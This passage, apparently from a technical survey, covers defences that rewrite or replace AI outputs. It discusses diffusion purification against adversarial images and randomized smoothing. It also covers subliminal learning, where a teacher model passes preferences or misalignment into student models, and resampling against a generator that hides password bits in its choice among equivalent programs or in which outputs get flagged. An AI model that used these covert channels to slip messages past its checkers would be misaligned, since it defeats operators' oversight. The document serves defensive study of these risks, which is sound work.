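| Light (α = 0.99) | 20% remains | 99% remains |
| Moderate (α = 0.90) | 2% remains | 90% remains |
| Heavy (α = 0.10) | 0.03% remains | 10% remains |

Light noise leaves a fifth of an unnatural change in place, and heavy noise destroys most of the content that the classifier needs. Moderate noise works well here, but only against changes to features that hardly vary in clean images. If an attacker changes a feature that varies widely, the purifier keeps most of the change as if it were content.

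Yuezhang and Wei measured the effect of the noise level on CIFAR-10. Their attacker knew the random numbers the purifier would use, which made the attack much harder to defend against than an ordinary one.

| Noising steps, out of 1,000 | Size of a small random change after purification | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% of original | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
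| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

The shrinking explains most of this protection. If purification reduces every change to 23% of its original size, the classifier only has to withstand the reduced change. Yuezhang and Wei used this figure and the sizes of change that fool the classifier to predict an accuracy of 26.0% at 100 steps, close to the measured 23.7%.

Too much noise also lowers accuracy under attack. Nie and colleagues found that the best level for this kind of attack was 7.5% of the noising process. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used a stricter test and found that the best level was about 20%. A weak test can therefore lead a developer to add too little noise. Accuracy on unattacked images falls steadily as the noise increases, so the developer also has to decide how much of that accuracy to give up.

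The right amount of noise also depends on the image and the classification task. Large images can withstand more noise than small ones before their content becomes unrecognisable. Nie and colleagues ran up to half of the noising process on large portraits, and a classifier that only had to tell whether the person wore glasses still got 94% of unattacked images right.

### Accuracy in the original and later tests

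DiffPure looked like a large advance in 2022. Under attack, it got 70.64% of CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 65.24% for the best classifier that used adversarial training without extra data. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, it got 40.93% right when the attack could change each colour value by at most 4.

Lee and Kim repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a better way of finding harmful changes, and DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.84%. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (May 2026), Du, Hill and Cai calculated exactly how the purifier responds to changes. Earlier researchers had often approximated this to save memory. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy under attack with two sizes of classifier.

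| Test | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | – | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026, one redraw | 45.69% | – |
| Du and colleagues, 2026, average of 50 redraws | 42.75% | – |

The best-supported figure is therefore about 43% to 46%. Three teams using different methods got similar results, so the original 70% was clearly too high. The defence still helps a great deal, since an undefended classifier gets nothing right under attack.

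The stricter tests also reversed the comparison with adversarial training. In Lee and Kim's tests, an adversarially trained classifier scored 66.01% on CIFAR-10, about 19 points more than DiffPure with a classifier of the same size. On photographs of house numbers, DiffPure scored 34.30%, compared with 60.90% for the best adversarially trained classifier. On ImageNet, DiffPure's 38.71% was close to the original figure, but Lee and Kim ran a much shorter attack there, so this result is weaker evidence.

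Nie and colleagues reported that purifying images before passing them to an adversarially trained classifier improved accuracy under attack. In Lee and Kim's test, purification instead lowered the best such classifier's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

Purification does have an advantage against kinds of attack the defender didn't expect. Li and colleagues retrained a diffusion model to remove adversarial changes, which raised its accuracy under the usual attack from 42.2% to 47.7%. The best adversarially trained classifier scored 70.7% on that attack, but only 8.5% and 29.0% on two attacks that limited the change in other ways. The retrained purifier scored 49.6% and 63.3% on these two attacks, which neither model had been trained on.

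### Why the tester has to know the defence

An attack designed for an undefended classifier may fail against a purifier just because nobody adapted it. Li and colleagues ran four attacks on DiffPure without using any knowledge of the purifier, and DiffPure's accuracy on the house number photographs averaged 92.2%. Lee and Kim measured 34.30% on the same collection with the same limit on changes.

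Li and colleagues consider the uninformed attacks more realistic because outsiders often can't see inside a system. That is reasonable for an attacker with little time or skill, but DiffPure's method is public, so a determined attacker could build a copy and practise on it. A developer who reports only the higher figure is relying on attackers not to do this. Jiang and colleagues' tests of rewritten text have the same gap.

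Even an informed test can miss a defense's weakness. *Keep It Real* (2025) tried two attacks on a diffusion purifier. Accuracy was 69% under the first, which the paper took as a sign that the attack had not worked, and averaged 28% under the second. The second attack took two days on two high-end processors. Such long running times make it tempting to stop at an attack that fails, and a developer has little reason to keep looking for a better one.

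When a defence succeeds in a test, this therefore shows only that the search used in that test found no harmful change. For example, the usual tests limit how far each colour value may move, but an attacker may have no reason to stay within that limit. *TARO* (2026) reports a test with changes that look more like the natural variation between images. Two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0%, though newer designs did better. This fits the simplified case above, in which purification keeps most of a change to a feature that varies widely in clean images.

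The stricter methods are becoming more common. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which presents a newer purifier, adopts the exact calculations from the start.

### How randomness can hide a weakness

Someone searching for harmful changes usually makes small adjustments to the input and watches how the classifier's output changes. A random purifier makes the effect of each adjustment hard to measure. Yuezhang and Wei found that the purifier's output depended about 170 times as much on its random numbers as on small changes to the input. A weak search may therefore find no harmful changes even if many exist, and the defence then gets a high score because the search was difficult.

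Nie and colleagues compared the usual random method of removing noise with one that adds no randomness after the initial noise. The random version scored 70.64% under attack and the other 39.86%, which they took as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence. In Lee and Kim's stricter test of two similar versions, the random one scored 44.77% and the other 37.15%. The gap shrank from 31 points to 8, so most of the apparent benefit probably came from the weakness of the original test.

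Some of the benefit from randomness is real, because attackers normally can't know the random numbers in advance either. In Yuezhang and Wei's experiments, accuracy under a basic attack was 71.9% when the tester didn't know the numbers and 23.7% when the tester did. They call the 23.7% the genuine part of the protection. That figure is right for a system that reuses numbers or lets an attacker predict them, but too pessimistic for one that draws new numbers for every image and keeps them secret.

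Testing with only one redraw per image can also distort a score, because the result depends partly on luck. The test can count an attacked image as a success even if the classifier gets most redraws of it wrong, and an ordinary image as a failure even if the classifier gets most redraws right. When Du and colleagues averaged the classifier's scores over 50 redraws, accuracy on unattacked images rose from 89.0% to 93.3%, while accuracy under attack fell from 45.7% to 42.8%.

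An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly also benefits from luck. If the classifier gets an attacked image right 90% of the time, a test with one redraw will probably count it as safe, but ten submissions have a 65% chance of producing at least one error. An attacker trying to get past an upload filter may need only one error. *DiffBreak* concludes that the protection of diffusion purification "collapses" when a test accounts for randomness and repeated submissions.

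### Randomized smoothing and its certified bound

Randomized smoothing also adds random noise to an image, but it comes with a proof of robustness to adversarial changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a system that makes many noisy copies of an image, has a classifier label each one, and returns the most common label. If the vote is too close, the system abstains.

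Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the most common label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.977 becomes 2. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values, which here run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.977 and p_B = 0.023, for example, R is 0.5.

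The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. A change of size *d* moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by *d*. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier, among all those that give label A with probability p_A before the move, would lose the most from it. Even this worst classifier still gives label A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹. This stays above one half as long as *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is what the formula for R gives with two labels. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works or what the attacker knows, so a cleverer attack cannot overturn it.

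Cohen and colleagues used this method to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet against any change smaller than 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the figure to 71.1% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classification. For changes up to 1.5, *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raised the best certified accuracy from 36.0% to 53.0%.

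Carlini and colleagues use a diffusion model to estimate the clean image in a single step. Classifiers were more accurate on these estimates than on images from the full multi-step process, perhaps because the full process generates new details in place of those hidden by the noise. Voting over many noisy copies can work even if each copy isn't turned into a realistic picture.

Certifying an image takes a lot of computation because the system has to estimate p_A precisely. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image. At the speed they report, this takes about two minutes per image on one high-end processor. The estimate also leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong, which the operator can reduce by using more copies.

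The certified 71.1% on ImageNet covers much smaller changes than DiffPure's 38.71%, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A change of size 0.5 could alter 1,000 pixels by about 4 on the 0–255 scale. The DiffPure test allowed a change of 4 to every colour value in the image, which gives a total size of about 6.

The two approaches can be compared on CIFAR-10 for image changes of size 0.5. Carlini and colleagues certified an accuracy of up to 65.5%, while DiffPure scored 79.45% in Lee and Kim's test. The certified accuracy is a minimum that holds against every attack of that size, but a better attack could still lower DiffPure's score.

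An operator could also certify DiffPure by running it many times on each image and taking a vote, since the theorem allows a random classifier. But DiffPure's usual noise on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a σ of only about 0.17. Even if 100,000 runs all gave the same label, the certificate would cover changes only up to about 0.65 at 99.9% confidence, while the usual test, which limits changes to 8 per colour value, allows changes of up to 1.74.

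## Paraphrases that still carry traits of the model that wrote them

A language model can remove an attacker's synonyms and misspellings by rewriting a text, as the learned rewriters for classifier inputs do. But the new wording may carry traces of the model that wrote it. Research on subliminal learning shows that such traces can change another model that trains on the text, even if the text looks ordinary.

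### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They gave one model, the teacher, standing instructions saying that it loved owls. The teacher then continued sequences of random numbers, and the researchers removed any output that referred to the trait. They trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining sequences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Training on program code or worked maths solutions had similar effects. Teachers trained to behave badly in general also passed on that behaviour.

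The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same base model. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain why. It shows that if the two models share a starting point, a small enough training step on any teacher output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose that the teacher's parameters differ from the base model's by a small vector *d*. Its output on some input then differs from the base model's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each parameter affects the output. A student that starts from the base model and takes a step to reduce the squared difference changes its parameters by a multiple of JᵀJd. The part of that step in the direction of *d* is proportional to

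dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is never negative, whatever the input is about. A student with a different base has a different *J*, so its step has no particular reason to point towards the teacher.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with three small models. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. When the trait was Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control, a student of an ordinary teacher. But some Qwen students named the teacher's animal less often than the control did.

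The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell sequences from a teacher model with a preference for pandas apart from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1, so a checker of this kind would have found almost nothing to flag.

### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could carry a model's trait when a different model had already fixed their meaning. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify objects. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and should put that love into its answers, then had it paraphrase each sentence 15 or 16 times. A control teacher, the same model without those instructions, did the same.

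GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for fidelity, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95. They also discarded paraphrases containing words linked to the animal, such as "ocean" for dolphins. To check the filter, they had GPT-5-mini rescore samples for dolphins and eagles. It rejected about 2% of the paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted, and the researchers found no systematic change of meaning in the rejected ones.

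They then trained fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases from each teacher and asked each copy 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. The table shows how often the answer was the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Before training | Control teacher | Animal-loving teacher | Difference between teachers, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
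| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |

Two traits passed strongly and two weakly, while the owl result could be chance. The intervals understate the uncertainty of the weak effects because they reflect variation between questions, not between repeated training runs. The control paraphrases alone raised the elephant's share by 2.8 points, more than the elephant-loving teacher added. The dolphin effect is much larger than any change the control paraphrases caused.

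In a second experiment, the original sentences attacked the teacher's favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The effect changed little, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. The control teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences did not significantly raise either preference, so frequent mentions of the animal don't explain the result.

A few paraphrases did soften the attack. One sentence said that ecosystems would gain from reallocating dolphin budgets, and the teacher paraphrased this as a gain from redirecting funds *towards* dolphins. The researchers found seven such cases for dolphins and two for eagles, or 0.3% and 0.1% of the accepted paraphrases they checked. These are probably too few to account for effects of this size.

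Still, Gisler and colleagues had no independent human check of fidelity, so they can't rule out small differences in meaning that both judges missed. They tested only animal preferences, and used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. A model that has a preference but no instruction to express it might pass on less of it. They showed that a rewriter can add its own trait to text that another model wrote, but didn't test whether a rewriter without the trait would remove it from text that already had it.

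### Rewriting by a different model

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the base model matters. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction. The shift makes the teacher favour cats and also changes which numbers it chooses, in ways peculiar to that model. A student with the same base model can imitate those choices by learning the same shift, which makes it favour cats too.

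When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher but kept the instruction, nearly all the effect disappeared. The same mechanism explained most of the transfer through code and paraphrases. But the shift was of little use across models. Applying OLMo's own version of the shift made OLMo worse at predicting a Qwen teacher's numbers, so training on those numbers would not push OLMo to learn it.

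Some traits pass between different models, though. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers instructed a Qwen teacher to identify as a particular model, such as Claude or GPT. They then removed all such names from its outputs and trained a Gemma student on those outputs. The student eventually ranked the teacher's assigned identity first for all five identities tested, in some cases only after 100,000 examples. Animal and plant preferences also passed between model families, but more weakly and less consistently than within one. Using a different base model therefore lowers the risk but does not remove it.

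The amount of data also affects how strongly traits transfer. Dong and colleagues trained students on data from teachers based on the same model. The teacher's animal gained more than every alternative for only 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. With a teacher instructed to be evil, training on 40,000 number sequences raised the student's rate of unsafe answers to 34%, compared with 2% for a control. A developer who tests a small sample of the data could miss an effect that appears at full scale.

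The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Blank and colleagues saw it when they trained a small set of added parameters, but not when they trained all the parameters of three models. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, could not reliably pass on misalignment in the models they studied. They also found that paraphrasing the training prompts did not reliably stop animal preferences from transferring. A penalty for drifting from the base model early in training worked better. In maths training, it cut the average rise in preference for the teacher's favourite animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, with little loss of maths ability.

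None of this settles how much of one model's influence survives when another model rewrites its text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured a related quantity, how well a classifier can tell which of five chatbots wrote a text. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time on the original texts, and one trained on GPT-4o mini's paraphrases of them was right 91.4% of the time. With summaries instead of paraphrases, accuracy fell to 58.1%, while guessing would give 20%. A paraphrase must keep the content, and chatbots differ in what they include and how much detail they give.

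These figures show that a paraphrase by another model leaves much of the first model's influence in place. Recognising the author is different from inheriting its traits, though, so a trait might not survive the rewrite. Classifiers were at most 60% accurate at telling apart texts that one model had produced under different sampling settings, where guessing gives 50%. A resample from the same model therefore probably has much the same habits as the output it replaces.

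### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

A developer who suspects that a teacher has an unwanted trait often doesn't know which trait to test for. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, is instead used to look for the trait in the students' parameters. The teacher generates datasets for several tasks, and the developer trains a separate copy of the base model on each. The method relies on the assumption that the trait changes every copy in nearly the same way, while the skills for each task change the copies by different amounts.

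In the simplest case, the method weights each direction of change by its average size divided by its variance across the copies. Suppose the trait's change averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, and a skill's change averages 5 with a variance of 4. The trait then gets a weight of 100 and the skill 1.25, whereas a plain average would give the skill five times as much weight as the trait.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with nine animals and ten tasks. Six tasks were continuing lists of numbers, names, colours, chemical elements, minerals or musical instruments. The others were writing code, solving maths problems, answering common-sense questions and summarising news. For each task, they estimated the trait's direction from the other nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on that task. They report that this suppressed the preference in every task and preserved performance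 in the nine where they measured it. They don't give an overall percentage, and some students had no trait to remove. Summaries, for example, passed on the preference for whales almost completely but not the one for giraffes.

To learn what the trait was, they subtracted several times the estimated amount. This overcorrection made the student mention the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. It also ruined the student's performance on the tasks, so this step is useful only for diagnosis.

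STIFLE needs access to the students' parameters and enough varied data from the same teacher. It returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The test favoured the method because the teacher had the same instruction in every task. A trait that appears only in certain situations might not change every student in the same way.

The student's trait may also differ from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. Gisler and colleagues counted only the teacher's preferred animal, so their owl result doesn't rule out a shift towards some other bird.

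### Who should rewrite a flagged output

Asking a distrusted generator to rephrase its own flagged output is a poor remedy because the new text also has the generator's habits. Gisler and colleagues' results suggest that this is true even if the paraphrase is faithful. A paraphrase by a trusted model replaces the wording but keeps the content that the generator chose. A fallback model that answers the original request without seeing the flagged output avoids both problems, though it has its own habits. The operator would also need to know whether the fallback and the generator share a base model, since models with different product names can.

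These habits matter most if a developer later trains a model on the outputs. In that case, replacing only flagged outputs would do little to prevent subliminal learning. With the 6.5% flag rate from the first section's example, 9,350 of every 10,000 outputs would still come from the generator, and nothing in them would look suspicious. Even a strict limit on leaked bits per response, like the one in consensus sampling, allows many bits to leak over thousands of responses.

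Gisler and colleagues measured the effect of training on many outputs, and the preference for dolphins appeared after ten passes through 10,000 paraphrases. They did not test whether a single paraphrase could harm a reader, and someone who received one would have an accurate restatement of a sentence about microscopes. For a single flagged output, the more obvious danger is in the content. If a program contains a planted flaw, a rewrite that preserves everything the program does will also preserve the flaw, whichever model writes it.

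## How resampling resembles canonicalization and where it differs

When many outputs look equally acceptable, an adversary can use the choice among them to hide a message or fool a classifier. Canonicalization and resampling both take that choice away, the first by applying a fixed rule and the second by drawing a new output at random. Whether resampling works as well as a fixed rule depends on which model generates the new output.

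### One program with 16 versions

Suppose a program has four places where either of two forms works equally well, such as the order of two independent statements. That gives 2⁴ = 16 versions that all do the same thing, so the choice of version can carry four bits. Suppose also that someone has trained the generator to leak four bits of a password from its instructions through this choice. A checker that reads the program finds nothing wrong, because every version is ordinary code.

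If the operator converts the program to a standard form, readers always receive the same version and learn nothing about the password. Someone who guesses the four bits will be right one time in 16.

A fresh draw from an independent source, such as a fallback model that was given neither the password nor the first program, also carries zero bits about the password. The version still varies, but independently of the password. The 16 versions don't have to be equally likely, as long as each version's probability is the same for every password.

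A new output from the same generator can carry all four bits. The password is still in the instructions and the training has not changed, so the generator can produce the same version again. If it encodes the password in only half its outputs and picks a version at random in the rest, each output, whether original or resampled, carries about 1.2 bits on average.

Resampling from the same model removes a message that an outsider hid in the first draw's random numbers, as long as no one has tampered with the second draw's random numbers.

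The 16-version example assumes a generator that works against its operator, which most of the experiments on resampling did not.

### The same choice in cryptography

Encryption programs normally use random numbers, so each message has many valid encrypted forms. A tampered program can leak the user's secret key through the form it produces. *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) contrasts two defences. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway had proposed encryption with only one valid form per message, which suppresses what the paper calls "freedom of choice". The paper's own defence is a reverse firewall, a separate machine between the user's computer and the network that can add fresh randomness to outgoing messages. The machine knows none of the user's secrets, so the randomness it adds can't depend on them. The recipient can still decrypt the original message.

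Canonicalization is resampling from a set with only one member. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) shows this relationship with a firewall that replaces each digital signature with one drawn uniformly from all the valid signatures on the same document. The paper treats signature schemes that allow only one valid signature per document as a special case, in which the draw has only one possible result.

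These papers don't discuss language models, so applying the comparison to language models is an inference. The firewalls work because the party that makes the new draw doesn't know the secret. Resampling from the same generator doesn't meet that condition.

Random drawing also fails as a protection if the adversary decides when to stop. *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls* (Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz) describes two computers that agree on a secret key by each contributing a random number. If the second computer sees the first one's contribution, it can force the key to begin with a zero, even though every draw is random, by redrawing its own number until that happens. This takes two draws on average.

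In the 16-version example, a checker with access to the password could do the same by rejecting every version except the one that encodes it. If all versions are equally likely, this would take 16 draws on average, and the accepted program would carry all four bits even though it came from an independent source. Limiting the number of draws reduces the leak. A checker that can accept one of three draws or none has four options, so it can convey at most two bits. Consensus sampling's limit on leaks comes from the same counting argument.

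The checker therefore has to be independent of the generator too. Watts and Sokol used the same or similar models for both, which is reasonable for catching mistakes but risky if the generator is the adversary.

### Rewriting everything or only what looks suspicious

Some network security devices apply canonicalization to all traffic. An intrusion detection system monitors the data entering a site for signs of attack, but it may interpret the data differently from the computer that receives it. In an example from *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001), an attacker sends two conflicting letters for each of four positions. Depending on its software and on which packets arrive, the receiving computer may read "root", "nice" or any of 14 other combinations. To follow every reading, a monitor would need to run 16 analyses in parallel, and each further position would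 double that number.

Their solution is a traffic normalizer, a device that rewrites the data before it reaches the monitor or the receiving computer. For example, it could keep the original letter for each position and overwrite the conflicting one, so that the monitor and the computer both read "noct".

Handley and colleagues recommend normalizing everything a device can normalize correctly, even where they know of no attack. An attack they have missed may still fail because they have "normalized away the degrees of freedom to express the attack". Flagging only odd traffic would work less well, since much harmless traffic is odd. Their normalizer made 112,308 changes to 100,000 packets recorded at a research laboratory. It handled about 101,000 packets a second on a PC that cost less than $1,000, so normalizing all traffic was affordable.

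Replacement usually affects far fewer outputs than canonicalization. In the first section's example, the system replaces 650 of 10,000 outputs. If each of the 10,000 is a program with 16 versions that the checker can't tell apart, each can carry 4 bits, for a total of 40,000. Replacing the 650 flagged programs with independent fallbacks removes 2,600 of those bits, while converting every program to a standard form removes them all.

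The flags can also carry information. If readers can recognise a fallback output, a generator that can trigger flags at will can send a message by choosing which outputs get replaced. At a flag rate of 6.5%, this pattern can carry up to 0.35 bits per output, or about 3,500 bits over 10,000 outputs. In this worst case, replacement adds more capacity than it removes.

Ateniese and colleagues' firewall faces a similar problem with invalid signatures. It shuts down permanently when it receives one, and they prove that a firewall can't preserve both the scheme's function and its security without shutting down this way. This is probably because a tampered program could otherwise leak one bit at a time by producing either a valid or an invalid signature. A public AI service can hardly shut down at the first flag, because many flags are false positives.

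Operators still have good reasons to replace only flagged outputs. Using a fallback for everything would mean giving up the stronger model, and most ordinary text has no standard form.

### Keeping or changing the meaning

Canonicalization preserves meaning only as its rules define it. For example, each internet packet has a counter that limits how many routers it can pass through. A normalizer can raise low counters to stop attackers from sending packets that reach the monitor but expire before they reach the target. This breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that maps a route by sending packets that expire on purpose. Sometimes no rule is right, as when Handley and colleagues describe data that one program reads as "robot" and another as "root", depending on a setting that the normalizer can't see.

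*Minimal Requisite Fidelity* is how much detail a device should preserve. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it as a level that is acceptable to users but destroys hidden communication. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, which introduced the term, focuses on network traffic because standards define what that data means. For images, acceptable fidelity is subjective.

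Resampling doesn't need such a definition. Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on three sources of images, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in pictures such as a horse running through a meadow. The pictures looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. Consensus sampling returned none of that source's pictures in 30 trials, and with a limit of four draws it never abstained. An accepted picture still fits the request but may show a different horse from the rejected one. The test was easy because the two honest sources were the same model and so agreed completely. With only 30 trials, the true rate of returning a picture from the bad source, or of abstaining, could be as high as 12%.

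When the output is code, resampling can replace a working program with a broken one. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) reports three rounds of regenerating low-level programs for AI chips on the same 27 tasks. The rounds solved 8, 5 and 8 tasks, with only four tasks solved every time and 11 solved at least once. These figures imply that replacing a working program with another round's attempt would give a working program only two times in three, while replacing a broken one would do so 12% of the time. A false positive therefore does much more harm here than in the first section's example, where 98% of new outputs were good.

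Tests can confirm only part of a program's meaning. *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026), which studies replacing outside libraries with regenerated code, warns that code can pass the existing tests and still behave differently in cases those tests don't cover.

But sometimes an output's meaning has to change. If a program deletes a user's files, its standard form deletes them too, while a resample or a fallback may not.

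An operator can combine canonicalization and resampling by converting every program to a standard form and replacing the ones that a checker flags. Network devices already combine fixed rules with nearly random changes. Handley and colleagues' normalizer sets unused padding to zero, and they planned to encrypt packets' identification numbers, which would otherwise reveal how many packets a computer has sent. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) proposes changing the normalization rules at random, which makes it harder for a hidden channel to adapt to gaps in them.

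### The cases side by side

| Method | Source of the new version | Trigger | Kept from the original | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated checking with regeneration | Same model | Too few approvals | Nothing | Failures fall exponentially with cost, if checkers approve some safe answer more often than every unsafe one | 6.6 times the price of an unchecked answer in the maths test |
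| Consensus sampling | One of several models | Low probability under the other models | Nothing | Risk at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models | Abstention |
| Fallback at Anthropic and OpenAI | Weaker model | Classifier's flag | Any text already streamed (Anthropic) | None proved | Weaker answers, often after false positives |
| Simplex architecture | Verified controller | Command that could make the machine unrecoverable | Nothing | Safety, if the model of the machine is right | More cautious control |
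| Normalize-and-predict | Fixed rules | None, applies to every program | What the program does | Same answer for all versions that the rules merge | 10 to 14 points of accuracy in the authorship test |
| Traffic normalizer | Fixed rules | None, applies to all traffic | The data, but not every technical field | Removes only the ambiguities its rules cover | Some diagnostic tools stop working |
| Reverse firewall | Fresh randomness | None, applies to every message | The message inside the encryption | No leak through the choice of form, under cryptographic assumptions | Needs a suitable protocol |
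| DiffPure | Diffusion model | None, applies to every image | Broad content | None for the usual version | Computation and some accuracy on ordinary images |
| Paraphrasing | Language model | None, applies to every text | Most of the meaning | None, and the rewriter can add its own traits | An extra model call per text |

Some safeguards for controlled machines combine features of both methods. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) distinguishes validators, which check a whole plan before use, from filters, which change an action as the machine carries it out. In the earlier speed example, a filter that picks the nearest safe action changes every proposal from 60 to 100 km/h to 60, so the choice among those speeds no longer carries information. The filter leaves lower speeds unchanged, so the choice among them can still carry a message.
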